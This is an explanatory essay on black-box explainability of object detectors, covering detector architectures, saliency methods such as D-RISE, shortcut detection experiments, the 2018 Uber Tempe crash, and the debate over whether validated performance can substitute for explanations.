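# Black-box explainability of object detectors, and what it means to report that a model offers no explanations

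## How object detectors work and why they are called black boxes

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around the supposed object), a class label such as "person" or "sink", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors count seals in drone surveys, flag suspicious regions on X-rays and help cars avoid pedestrians. Nearly all of them today are deep neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in the network, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of example images, so nobody writes the rules by which it recognises a sink.

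A detector gives the user a result such as "sink, 0.91" and four coordinates, without showing what in the picture led to it. This is roughly why researchers call detectors black boxes, and a field has grown up around explaining them. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, found 1,070 Google Scholar results from 2022 that mention both explainable AI and object detection, and 3,680 from 2024. Keyword hits are a loose measure, and the two reviewers still describe the work as scarce compared with work on image classifiers, the simpler models that give one label to a whole picture.

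### One image through a detector

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that researchers still use as a reference point. In this detector, a photograph of a kitchen, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, first passes through a stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and turn it into a coarser grid called a feature map. Each cell holds hundreds of numbers that summarise the patterns around one spot. Neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart in the photograph, so the grid is roughly 60 by 40 cells.

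Every cell has nine template boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which gives about 20,000 anchors for one photograph. For each anchor, a small sub-network computes an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object of any class. It also computes four corrections that shift and resize the anchor to fit the object better.

Many of these boxes are near-copies of one another, and removing the copies requires a measure of overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose two boxes each measure 10 by 10, and one sits 5 units to the right of the other. They share a strip 5 wide and 10 high, so the intersection is 50. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150. The IoU is therefore 50/150, or 1/3, even though half of each box lies inside the other. If the second box also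 moves down by 5, the IoU falls to 25/175, or 1/7.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses IoU to remove duplicate boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the best box still left. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7, which left about 2,000 boxes per image, and at test time they passed at most 300 to the second stage.

That second stage gathers the features inside each surviving box and computes a probability for every class on the detector's list and a final correction to the box. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the explanation method D-RISE, represents a candidate at this point as a vector d = [L, O, P]. L holds the four corner coordinates, O is the objectness score and P is the list of class probabilities. In Faster R-CNN, objectness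 belongs to the first stage, so the final candidates omit O. Most candidates have a low probability for every class. A confidence threshold discards them, NMS runs once more, and the user receives the remaining candidates.

People choose the threshold, and their choice affects how much the detector finds. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection of equivocal spinal tuberculosis on X-ray*, trained a detector to mark suspicious regions on the X-rays of patients with confirmed disease. When they raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50, using the same network and X-rays, the share of annotated regions that the detector found dropped from 83% to 61%.

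The usual accuracy score therefore covers the whole range of thresholds. Evaluators compare the detections with boxes that people have drawn, and count a detection as correct if the class matches and the IoU reaches some level, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision summarizes the trade-off between them in one number per class, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that number over the classes. A stricter version also averages over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95. The tuberculosis detector scored 0.77 on the lenient version and 0.45 on the strict one, so many of its boxes were in about the right place but did not fit tightly. Neither version measures the evidence behind a detection.

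### Other families of detector

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, since it proposes regions first and classifies them afterwards. One-stage detectors skip the proposals. In the original YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, built for speed, a 7 by 7 grid covers the image and each cell predicts two boxes. A single pass through the network yields 98 boxes, encoded with their class probabilities in 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 numbers. The confidence score in this design is a product:

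Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU = Pr(class) × IoU

Here IoU stands for the network's estimate of how well its own box fits. A user who sees a score of 0.45 cannot tell whether it came from a class probability of 0.9 and a fit of 0.5, or from a class probability of 0.5 and a fit of 0.9.

Transformer detectors began with DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). DETR has a fixed set of "object queries", 100 of them for the standard COCO dataset according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). Each query is a slot that the network fills with either one box and label or the answer "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, and the network is penalized if a second slot reports the same object. The network therefore learns to avoid duplicates, which makes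 NMS unnecessary. The queries get information from the image through cross-attention, a set of weights that determine how much each image location contributes to each query.

All three of these name only classes from a list that their developers fixed in advance, whereas text-prompted detectors take the list from the user. Grounding DINO, released in 2023 and perhaps the best known, takes an image and a phrase such as "red mug" and returns boxes with scores for how well they match the words. Like *MDETR* (2021), it builds on DETR's queries. Text-prompted detectors are often parts of larger systems. *SketchXplain* (2026) used one called OWL-ViT to box each named concept in a picture before a second model traced its outline, because without the boxes the second model picked out spurious, distant spots. An explanation of a text-prompted detector has to account for both the image and the wording,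 since either can alter a detection.

### Two meanings of "black box"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box that everyday usage conflates: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, 2018) makes the same distinction, as does *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing for legislators by the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology.

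A model can be a black box in one sense but not the other. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, is proprietary, yet Rudin cites evidence that the model inside is fairly simple. Detectors are often the reverse, complex but public. Redmon and colleagues released their code and trained models, and Carion and colleagues did the same with DETR. A commercial detection service that returns only bounding boxes over the internet is a black box in both senses.

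Open weights remove the secrecy around a detector but don't make it any less complex. With the weights, a researcher can run the detector as often as needed and record every intermediate number. But Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability*, point out that image networks contain tens of millions of parameters, and that nobody can work out from their values why an image received its label, as one can with the coefficients of a regression. Rudin notes that with complicated but open models, we at least know what variables they use. This is useful for a bail model, because a variable that is absent cannot enter the calculation directly. But a detector's variables are all the pixels in the image, so knowing them rules out almost nothing. A model card (the short standard document on a model's purpose, performance and limits) can therefore truthfully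 list a detector's weights as open even though the detector is still a black box in the sense of being too complex to understand.

### Terms for explanations

"Black box" has another meaning when it describes explanation methods. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It alters the picture, runs the detector and compares the detections. A white-box method uses weights, internal activations or gradients, which measure how much an output would change if some number inside the network changed slightly. The label describes what the method needs, so a black-box method can also be used on a model whose internals are public. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, ran D-RISE, a black-box method, on public copies of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Usage varies, though. Their paper mentions two earlier methods that are called "black-box" but require gradients, and Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad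 apply "white-box" to simple models such as short decision trees.

Most explanations of detectors are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the prediction. An intrinsic explanation instead consists of what the model used to reach the prediction, such as the branch that a case followed in a short decision tree. Post-hoc and black-box are independent labels. For example, a method that computes gradients after the prediction is both post-hoc and white-box. The most common post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each part of the image mattered to one output.

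Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how right it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the model relied on. Suppose that the detector identified the kitchen sink mainly from the tap above it. A heatmap that highlights the basin would look right to most people but would be wrong about the model. The correct heatmap would highlight the tap, even though that might look like a mistake.

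*PIEDet* (2026), which proposes an intrinsic alternative to post-hoc explanations, notes that they come from a procedure separate from the detector's own computation, so they are not guaranteed to be faithful to it. Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model. That argument is strongest against surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complex one. It is weaker against saliency maps, which are offered only as partial descriptions, and a partial description can be true. Rudin objects to saliency maps because they don't explain what the network does with the region they highlight. She shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Even if both locate the important region correctly, they don't show how the network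 used it to reach either label.

Intrinsic explanations are not guaranteed to show why a model made a decision. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) builds explanations from DETR's cross-attention weights, which the model actually uses. But the paper also reports earlier research on transformers in which raw attention maps often failed to show the true basis of a decision.

### Why detectors are harder to explain than classifiers

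A classifier produces one list of class probabilities per image. To explain the label "kitchen", a saliency method finds which pixels affect the probability of "kitchen". Petsiuk and colleagues observe that the existing methods all needed a single number like this. YOLO's 1,470 outputs describe 98 boxes, most of which are unrelated to any given object, such as a sink. Explaining a detection therefore requires choosing one and keeping neighbouring objects out of the explanation. The second step is difficult. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a popular classifier method, to one person in a group, the map highlighted the other people too.

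Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* that an explanation has to cover both what the detector found and where. These can depend on different parts of the image. A cat's face may determine the label, while the tip of its tail determines how far the box extends. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) scores image regions separately for each, once by their effect on the class probability and once by the IoU between the new box and the original. It also points out that the size of a box generally depends on at least two points. A method that rates pixels one at a time can miss this, since neither end of an object fixes its length alone.

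The final filtering step causes subtler problems. Suppose two candidate boxes around the sink overlap almost entirely, A with a score of 0.80 and B with 0.78. NMS keeps A and deletes B. If covering a patch of worktop lowers A's score to 0.77 and leaves B's unchanged, NMS keeps B and deletes A instead. Anyone tracking box A would conclude that the worktop was decisive, even though the detector still reports a sink in almost the same place. Thresholds produce similar jumps. With a cut-off of 0.25, a drop from 0.26 to 0.24 removes a detection, while a drop from 0.90 to 0.30 leaves it on the list. *PhaseWin* (2026) lists this coupling of category, location, confidence and post-processing among the reasons why attribution is harder for detectors. Missed objects are the extreme case, because a user may want to know why the detector overlooked a backpack when there is no detection to start from.

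### What a bounding box leaves out

Petsiuk and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a detector's boxes do not capture everything important to its predictions. The fact that detectors already locate objects therefore doesn't mean they need less explaining than classifiers.

A detector's bounding box is a prediction of where the object is, and it needs explaining as much as the label does. Training penalises the network for mismatches between its boxes and the rectangles people drew around objects in the training images. YOLO's penalty is a squared error in position and size, while DETR's combines coordinate differences with a variant of IoU. Neither penalty rewards a box for covering the pixels the computation depended on, which is reason enough to doubt that the box shows them.

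A detector can predict a box without using all the pixels inside it, and it can also use pixels outside the box. In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, the features for one prediction come from a window about 228 pixels across (in the larger of the two networks that Ren and colleagues tested), yet the largest anchors measure 512 by 512. Parts of a big proposal can therefore lie outside the window that produced it. Ren and colleagues see no problem with this, since one can roughly guess the extent of an object from its middle. In YOLO and DETR, features from the entire image can feed every box, which is often an advantage. Redmon and colleagues credit this for YOLO mistaking background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN.

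Saliency maps suggest that detectors do use pixels outside the box and give uneven weight to those inside it. Petsiuk and colleagues found high importance on the tap for detections of sinks and on ski poles for detections of skis, in both cases outside the box. Inside the boxes around cats, the face counted for more than the body. The tap mattered because it appears above the sink in most of the training photographs, although the annotators had not included it as part of the sink. *Det-LIME* (2026) likewise allows for influential regions both within and around the box in drone images of seals. These findings are only as reliable as the heatmaps, but the argument from training and architecture does not depend on them.

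Some applied papers credit boxes with making a detector interpretable. Yuan and colleagues write that boxes provide "more intuitive spatial interpretability" than a label for the whole case. This is fair, since a box at the base of the spine shows a radiologist where to check for a problem. But even a correct box doesn't show whether the model relied on the bone itself or on some incidental feature of the film, and a model that relied on an incidental feature could be wrong about the next patient. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes cannot fully reveal which textures, edges or bone changes the model used. *A Systematic Literature Review of You Only Look Once Architectures*, which covers YOLO in healthcare, likewise warns that boxes and confidence levels may not be enough to explain why a detector flagged a lesion.

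*Detection of Interpretable and Fine-Grained Brain Tumor Magnetic Resonance Imaging* goes further than Yuan and colleagues by presenting more compact boxes, and heatmaps that line up better with the tumours, as evidence of improved interpretability. However, compact boxes are evidence of better localisation, and a heatmap that lines up with a tumour is plausible whether or not it is faithful to how the model made its prediction.

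The best case for treating boxes as explanations comes from political science. Scholz and colleagues wanted to recognise protest in 141,538 social media images from ten countries, using a method other researchers could inspect. They ran a model that finds and outlines objects, turned each image into a list of counts (5 posters, 19 people, 1 flag, 4 candles, no guns), and trained an ordinary classifier on the lists. Researchers can then see which named objects distinguish protest images from the rest. This explains the label "protest", but not why the first model identified a patch of pixels as a candle.

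In some systems, a box does mark evidence. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. To reach a grade, the network computes a map of the evidence for disease at each location. The developers drew boxes around the map's high-scoring regions, which typically contained lesions, although the network had learned only from grades for whole images. A detector instead learns its boxes from rectangles that annotators drew around objects.

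## What is lost when a detector gives no reasons

People can learn a lot about a detector without any explanation of its detections. They can measure its accuracy on chosen groups of images, compare its confidence scores with how often it is right, and keep a log of its outputs. How much they still lack depends on why they want an explanation.

### Finding shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for each X-ray. A subgroup test could catch this without an explanation, because the model's accuracy would fall on X-rays from a single type of scanner, where the scanner type can't help it. But the test requires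 that the hospital recorded the scanner type and that someone thought to check it.

Petsiuk and colleagues planted a shortcut in a detector to see whether their heatmaps would expose it. In every COCO image that contained a fire hydrant or a stop sign, they placed a round marker on an upper corner of the object's bounding box (for hydrants, a blue dot on the top-left corner). They then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). On test images without markers, mAP fell by 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, while the other classes were unaffected. These drops are relative, so a score of 0.60 for hydrants would become about 0.53.

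The researchers then moved the dot around. When it was well away from a hydrant, the detector reported a second hydrant where there was only background, and in one image it labelled a real hydrant as a bottle. When the dot was inside the box instead of on the corner, the detector drew a narrower box, so the dot affected location as well as labels. D-RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the detections change, highlighted the dot as the source of the false hydrant. The paper is inconsistent about the bottle label, which a caption attributes to the dot and the main text attributes to the resemblance between the top of a hydrant and a bottle top. A heatmap averaged over all the hydrant detections had a conspicuous spot in the top-left corner.

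The lower mAP was a sign of trouble, but it showed up only because the test images had no dots. A test set with the same dots would probably have looked fine. The lower score also doesn't show that the dot was the cause. Moving the dot and watching the detections does show this, without a heatmap, but the experimenters only knew to try it because they had put the dot there. They describe their analysis as retrospective. The average heatmap would be the most useful result for someone who didn't know about the dot, since a spot in the same corner of the hydrant boxes is hard to overlook.

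Heatmaps have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed the tap's role in detecting sinks only after looking at average heatmaps. They also describe earlier research in which grouping similar heatmaps revealed that a classifier relied on a watermark. When they tried the same grouping on COCO, they found no similar shortcut.

These successes don't show how often explanations miss a shortcut that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with image classifiers, not detectors. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then inserted the added signal into images that a network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of its answers switched to the marked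 class. For a normal comparison, they used networks whose answers switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

When an X-ray contained the tag, four gradient-based heatmap methods highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the heatmaps for hands scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 between the compromised network's heatmaps and the normal network's, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. The heatmaps therefore differed, but an engineer with only one network can't make that comparison, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

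False alarms were also common. Heatmaps for the normal networks highlighted the tag, even though those networks did not use it, and scored 0.41 to 0.81 against the same ideal map. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which makes sense because a heatmap marks places and blur is a quality of a whole area.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who saw explanations, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave the compromised model a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 from those who saw only its predictions. The explanations seem to have made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those using a method that measures the influence of a named concept, such as stripes,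 rejected the model.

The results may not carry over fully to detectors. D-RISE measures how the output changes when part of the image is hidden, so it should be less likely than a gradient method to highlight a tag that has no effect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods with a different measure and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. The safest reading is that heatmaps sometimes reveal an unsuspected shortcut, particularly if it is visible and someone averages over many images, but a clean-looking heatmap is poor evidence that the model uses no shortcut.

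### Diagnosing errors

Comparing a detector's output with annotated images is enough to show which objects it missed, boxed badly or mislabelled. The comparison does not show why the detector made these errors, and the remedy can depend on the reason.

Petsiuk and colleagues tried to supply reasons for all three kinds of error. In one image, the detector took a television for a microwave, and they used heatmaps to trace the mistake to the surroundings. In another, the handle of an umbrella had stretched the bounding box. For a backpack that the detector had missed, they computed a heatmap for the detection it should have made. The straps stood out, which suggests that the detector had picked up useful features and lost the backpack at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression, so an engineer might adjust the filtering. A blank heatmap would have suggested that the detector had never learned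 those features, and the engineer might instead collect more pictures of backpacks.

*On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Faster R-CNN detector trained to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay National Park. On 76 test images, its mAP was 0.98 at an IoU of 0.5, and 0.65 on the stricter version of the metric. The stricter score was 0.62 for small seals and 0.77 for large ones. These scores measure how well the detector finds seals of different sizes, but without explanations, readers can't tell whether it recognises the animals or the ice they tend to lie on.

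The researchers divided each image into superpixels, small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They first altered the patch touching a seal's box that lowered the detector's confidence most, then added another, and continued until the confidence fell below 0.5 or they reached 80 steps. Filling the patches with a plain background colour suppressed 97% of the detections and lowered confidence by 0.97 on average. Random noise suppressed 80%, and blurring only 21%.

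Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on intact body contours rather than on shortcuts in the surroundings. Their experiment supports the claim about contours better than the claim about surroundings. They altered only patches that touched the box or a thin ring around it, which showed that the detector needs the seal but not that it could manage without the ice. Testing that would require keeping the seal and changing what it is lying on. Their gradient-based heatmaps don't settle the question either. On average, 68% of the more strongly highlighted pixels were inside the annotated boxes with one method and 59% with another, so roughly a third or more were outside.

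A further test, with black patches, suppressed the detection in only 40 of the 76 images. The paper reports a flip rate of 100%, but this seems to count only the 40 successes, so it doesn't support the claim that black patches worked as well as the others. One possible reason for the failures is that a black patch on ice looks rather like a seal to this detector. Its false alarms are consistent with that. They included several patches of black ice, one with a confidence of 0.58, as well as four dark shapes at the edges of images and one in open water.

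The heatmaps for the black ice highlighted the ice itself. This usefully confirmed what anyone looking at the boxes would already have suspected, but it did not explain why the detector never learned to tell black ice from seals. The detector may have seen too little empty ice in training, since the researchers had removed photographs without any seals on floating ice.

### Investigating accidents

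In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car combined cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so its perception system was broader than an image detector. But like a detector, it labelled objects without giving reasons. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency for transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log:

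| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
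| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Someone who knows how Uber designed the software can learn a good deal from the log. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it disregarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. The woman was moving across the road the whole time, but the software treated her as a new object each time it changed her label. It also assumed no direction of travel for anything labelled "other". It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm.

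The log does not show what in the lidar data led the system to label her a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next. The NTSB says the system failed to label her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, since the design did not allow for jaywalkers. But its report also describes how the system could predict the path of someone away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept recognising that person as a pedestrian. The lack of a crosswalk therefore explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong label.

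Uber was able to improve the software without knowing why it had assigned any particular label. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, it recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the human operator looking at a phone instead of the road, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. An explanation of the labels would have been more useful for predicting who else the system might mislabel, such as someone pushing a wheelchair.

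### Contesting an outcome

The investigators had the log because Uber gave it to them. Someone who wants to contest a detection usually has much less information. Suppose a roadside camera flags a driver for holding a phone, but the object was a wallet. If the photograph is clear, the driver can win the dispute by pointing to it, without any account of how the detector works. Rudin notes that an explanation in this field concerns how a model works, not how the world works, and this driver's complaint is about what they were holding.

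Other complaints are about the model. For example, the driver may suspect that the detector flags anyone who wears dark gloves. Comparing error rates for drivers with and without gloves would test this, but usually only the system's operator has the images needed to calculate them. A heatmap of the driver's photograph could also support the complaint if it accurately shows what the detector relied on. If the heatmap contains false alarms like those Adebayo and colleagues found, it could highlight a glove that played no part in the detection.

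*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI, even if the explanations only approximate how the system reasons. This benefits a clinician whose decision was right. The greater worry for the person affected is that a plausible heatmap can also make a wrong decision harder to challenge, because it seems to give the reason for the model's output when the actual reason may be different.

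### Judging when to rely on a detector

A detection's confidence score is the simplest guide to whether the detection is right. The scores need to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of detections with scores near 0.8 should be correct. Developers can check this on annotated images, and users can then choose a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is. Zhou and colleagues warn that their seal detector's scores may be miscalibrated. Even well-calibrated scores only describe average accuracy on images like those used in the check. A user cannot tell from a score that a particular image contains a misplaced blue dot, or that the detector has mistaken the dot for evidence.

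An explanation could in principle give that warning, if the user has time to look at it and can recognise a bad reason. User studies are needed to show whether people do better with explanations. In Tempe, even an attentive operator would have had only two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. Users may therefore scrutinise a good detector the least, whether or not it provides heatmaps.

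### The case for relying on performance alone

Some philosophers of medicine deny that a system must explain its outputs to deserve trust. They point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Experienced clinicians often can't explain how they reached a judgement. We trust these treatments and clinicians because of their results. Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible on the theory that this would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

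The choice between an opaque system and an interpretable one is also a moral one, because if the opaque system finds more tumours, choosing the interpretable one means missing some of them. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report, but reject, the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". Post-hoc explanations do not easily resolve this choice. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* describes an objection by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues that the black box still makes the decisions even with such an explanation.

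The proposal resembles drug approval and does not require blind trust. Developers would state the task, test the system on data from several places and compare it with current practice in prospective trials. Regulators would restrict the system to the uses for which it passed, and audits would continue after release.

In a well-known case, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate, though many people took it for a dangerous mistake. Hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care protected them. The danger lay in using the prediction to decide who needed care, a task for which nobody had validated it. The case supports the view that validation can be enough without explanations, but this assumes that someone notices the difference between the two tasks. The difference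 is easier to notice after learning that the model predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

For many detectors, the argument seems right. Researchers who use the seal detector in the same park, with the same drone and at the same height, can count the seals in a sample of new photographs by hand and correct the total before anyone acts on it. In a review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman makes a similar distinction for medicine, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

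Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability partly by appealing to what clinicians want. An earlier version of their work, *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This preference matters in practice because a system can't help find tumours if clinicians don't use it, but that doesn't show the preference is wise.

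A more serious problem is that validation gives little information about rare events. If a type of failure never occurs in 76 test images, its true rate could still be almost 4% (the upper limit, with 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of images). Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators had sometimes met people crossing away from crosswalks, but this did not lead Uber to fix a design that did not account for jaywalkers. Defenders of the argument could fairly call this poor validation rather than a lack of explanation, since a staged test with a person pushing a bicycle might have exposed the flaw.

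The argument is weakest when deployment differs from the test data. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens a model's ability to generalise, or the decisions clinicians and machines make together. Test results carry over to a new place only if it resembles the old one in the respects that affect the model's output. Developers can compare the differences they think of, such as the scanner, the season or the lighting, but with an opaque detector they don't know whether the list is complete. If the hydrant detector had been validated on images with dots, it would have done worse on a street without them, even if the city, the camera and the weather had all matched.

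The experiments of Adebayo and colleagues suggest that explanations don't reliably fill this gap. But explanations can lead people to suspect a problem they hadn't considered, which they can then check with an ordinary test. For example, a bright spot in the corner of an average heatmap is a reason to erase whatever is there and run the detector again.

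## Explaining a detection by masking the image at random

The simplest way to find out whether part of a photograph matters to a detector is to cover that part and run the detector again. D-RISE does this thousands of times with random patterns, then combines the results into a heatmap for each detection. Petsiuk and colleagues built it on RISE, an earlier method for image classifiers by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018).

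Each pattern covers about half of the image in scattered patches. Covering one small patch at a time would be easier to interpret, but a detector can often recognise an object from the rest. When Andres and colleagues slid a masking window of 32 or 64 pixels across photographs of people working beside a robot arm, they got heatmaps for the arm's gripper but none for the people, probably because enough of each person was always visible.

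### Drawing the masks

Each mask begins as a small grid, usually 16 by 16 cells. A program sets each cell at random to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden), with equal chances. It then enlarges the grid until it is one cell wider and taller than the image, and crops it to the size of the image at a random position. For an image 640 pixels square, a cell is 40 pixels across and the enlarged grid is 17 × 40 = 680 pixels across, so the crop can shift by up to 40 pixels in each direction. Without the shift, the patches would always fall in the same places, and the heatmap could not separate two things inside one cell.

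The program then multiplies each pixel of the image by the mask's value at that point. A value of one leaves the pixel unchanged, and zero turns it black. Enlarging the mask blends neighbouring cells, so the patches have soft edges where the image is only dimmed.

The RISE paper gives two reasons for masking coarse patches instead of individual pixels. Slight changes to scattered pixels can greatly alter a network's confidence, and there are far too many pixel patterns to sample well. An image 640 pixels square has 2^409,600 possible pixel masks, whereas a 16 by 16 grid has 2^256, or about 10^77. A few thousand masks are a tiny fraction of even the smaller number, but they are still useful because D-RISE estimates only the average effect of each region, not the result of every combination.

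### Scoring each masked image

Suppose that the target is the kitchen sink. The detector processes each masked image and produces a fresh list of candidates, none of which is permanently assigned to the sink. D-RISE therefore compares every candidate with the original detection:

s(d_t, d_j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j

Here t marks the target and j the candidate, and L, P and O are the box, the class probabilities and the objectness score. The middle term is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities:

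cos(P_t, P_j) = (P_t · P_j) / (‖P_t‖ ‖P_j‖)

The class-similarity term equals 1 if the two detections' class probabilities are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. The formula omits the target's own objectness because Petsiuk and colleagues explained only confident detections and treated it as 1. They dropped the objectness term for Faster R-CNN, whose final candidates have no objectness score.

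A candidate with an IoU of 0.8, a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7 scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504. Multiplying the terms works like a logical "and", since one low value is enough to make the score low. For example, a candidate in almost the right place but with the wrong label might have an IoU of 0.95, a cosine similarity of 0.05 and an objectness of 0.9. The product is 0.04, but the average would be 0.63, which would wrongly suggest that the detector had more or less found the sink again.

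Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the probabilities. A candidate with 0.9 for "sink" and 0.1 for "bowl" matches the target as well as one with 0.09 and 0.01, so the formula reflects a general loss of confidence only through the objectness score. If a detector has no objectness score, the formula may not reflect such a loss unless the list also includes a probability for "background".

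The best-scoring candidate determines the weight of the mask. If the program compares all the candidates produced before non-maximum suppression, it doesn't matter which of two nearly identical boxes that step would have kept, because both match the target.

### Adding up the masks

The heatmap is the sum of all the masks, each multiplied by its weight:

H = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_N M_N

A region collects a high total if the detector tends to find the target when that region is visible. In a 2 by 2 grid with cells A, B, C and D, four masks might give these results:

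| Visible cells | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | | |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.7 | | 0.7 | |
| B and D | 0.1 | | 0.1 | | 0.1 |
| C and D | 0.1 | | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Cell A clearly matters most. B appears to matter much more than D, but nearly all of B's 0.9 comes from the mask it shares with A. If two further masks show A with D (weight 0.75) and B with C (weight 0.1), the totals become 2.25 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.95 for D, so B's lead over D almost disappears.

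Raw totals also favour regions that happened to be visible more often. The RISE paper defines a pixel's importance as the average score over the masks that leave it visible, and approximates this by dividing the total by the expected number of such masks. Microsoft's *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise* instead subtracts the total each pixel would have if every mask had the average weight. In the table, the average weight is 0.425 and each cell is visible twice, so the code would subtract 0.85 from each total. That leaves 0.65 for A, 0.05 for B, −0.05 for C and −0.65 for D. The code then rescales the values to between 0 and 1.

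### Missed objects and wrong boxes

The target can also come from a person, who draws a box around an object that the detector missed and labels it. D-RISE gives this target an objectness of 1, a probability of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all the others, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods can't do this, because they have no detection to start from.

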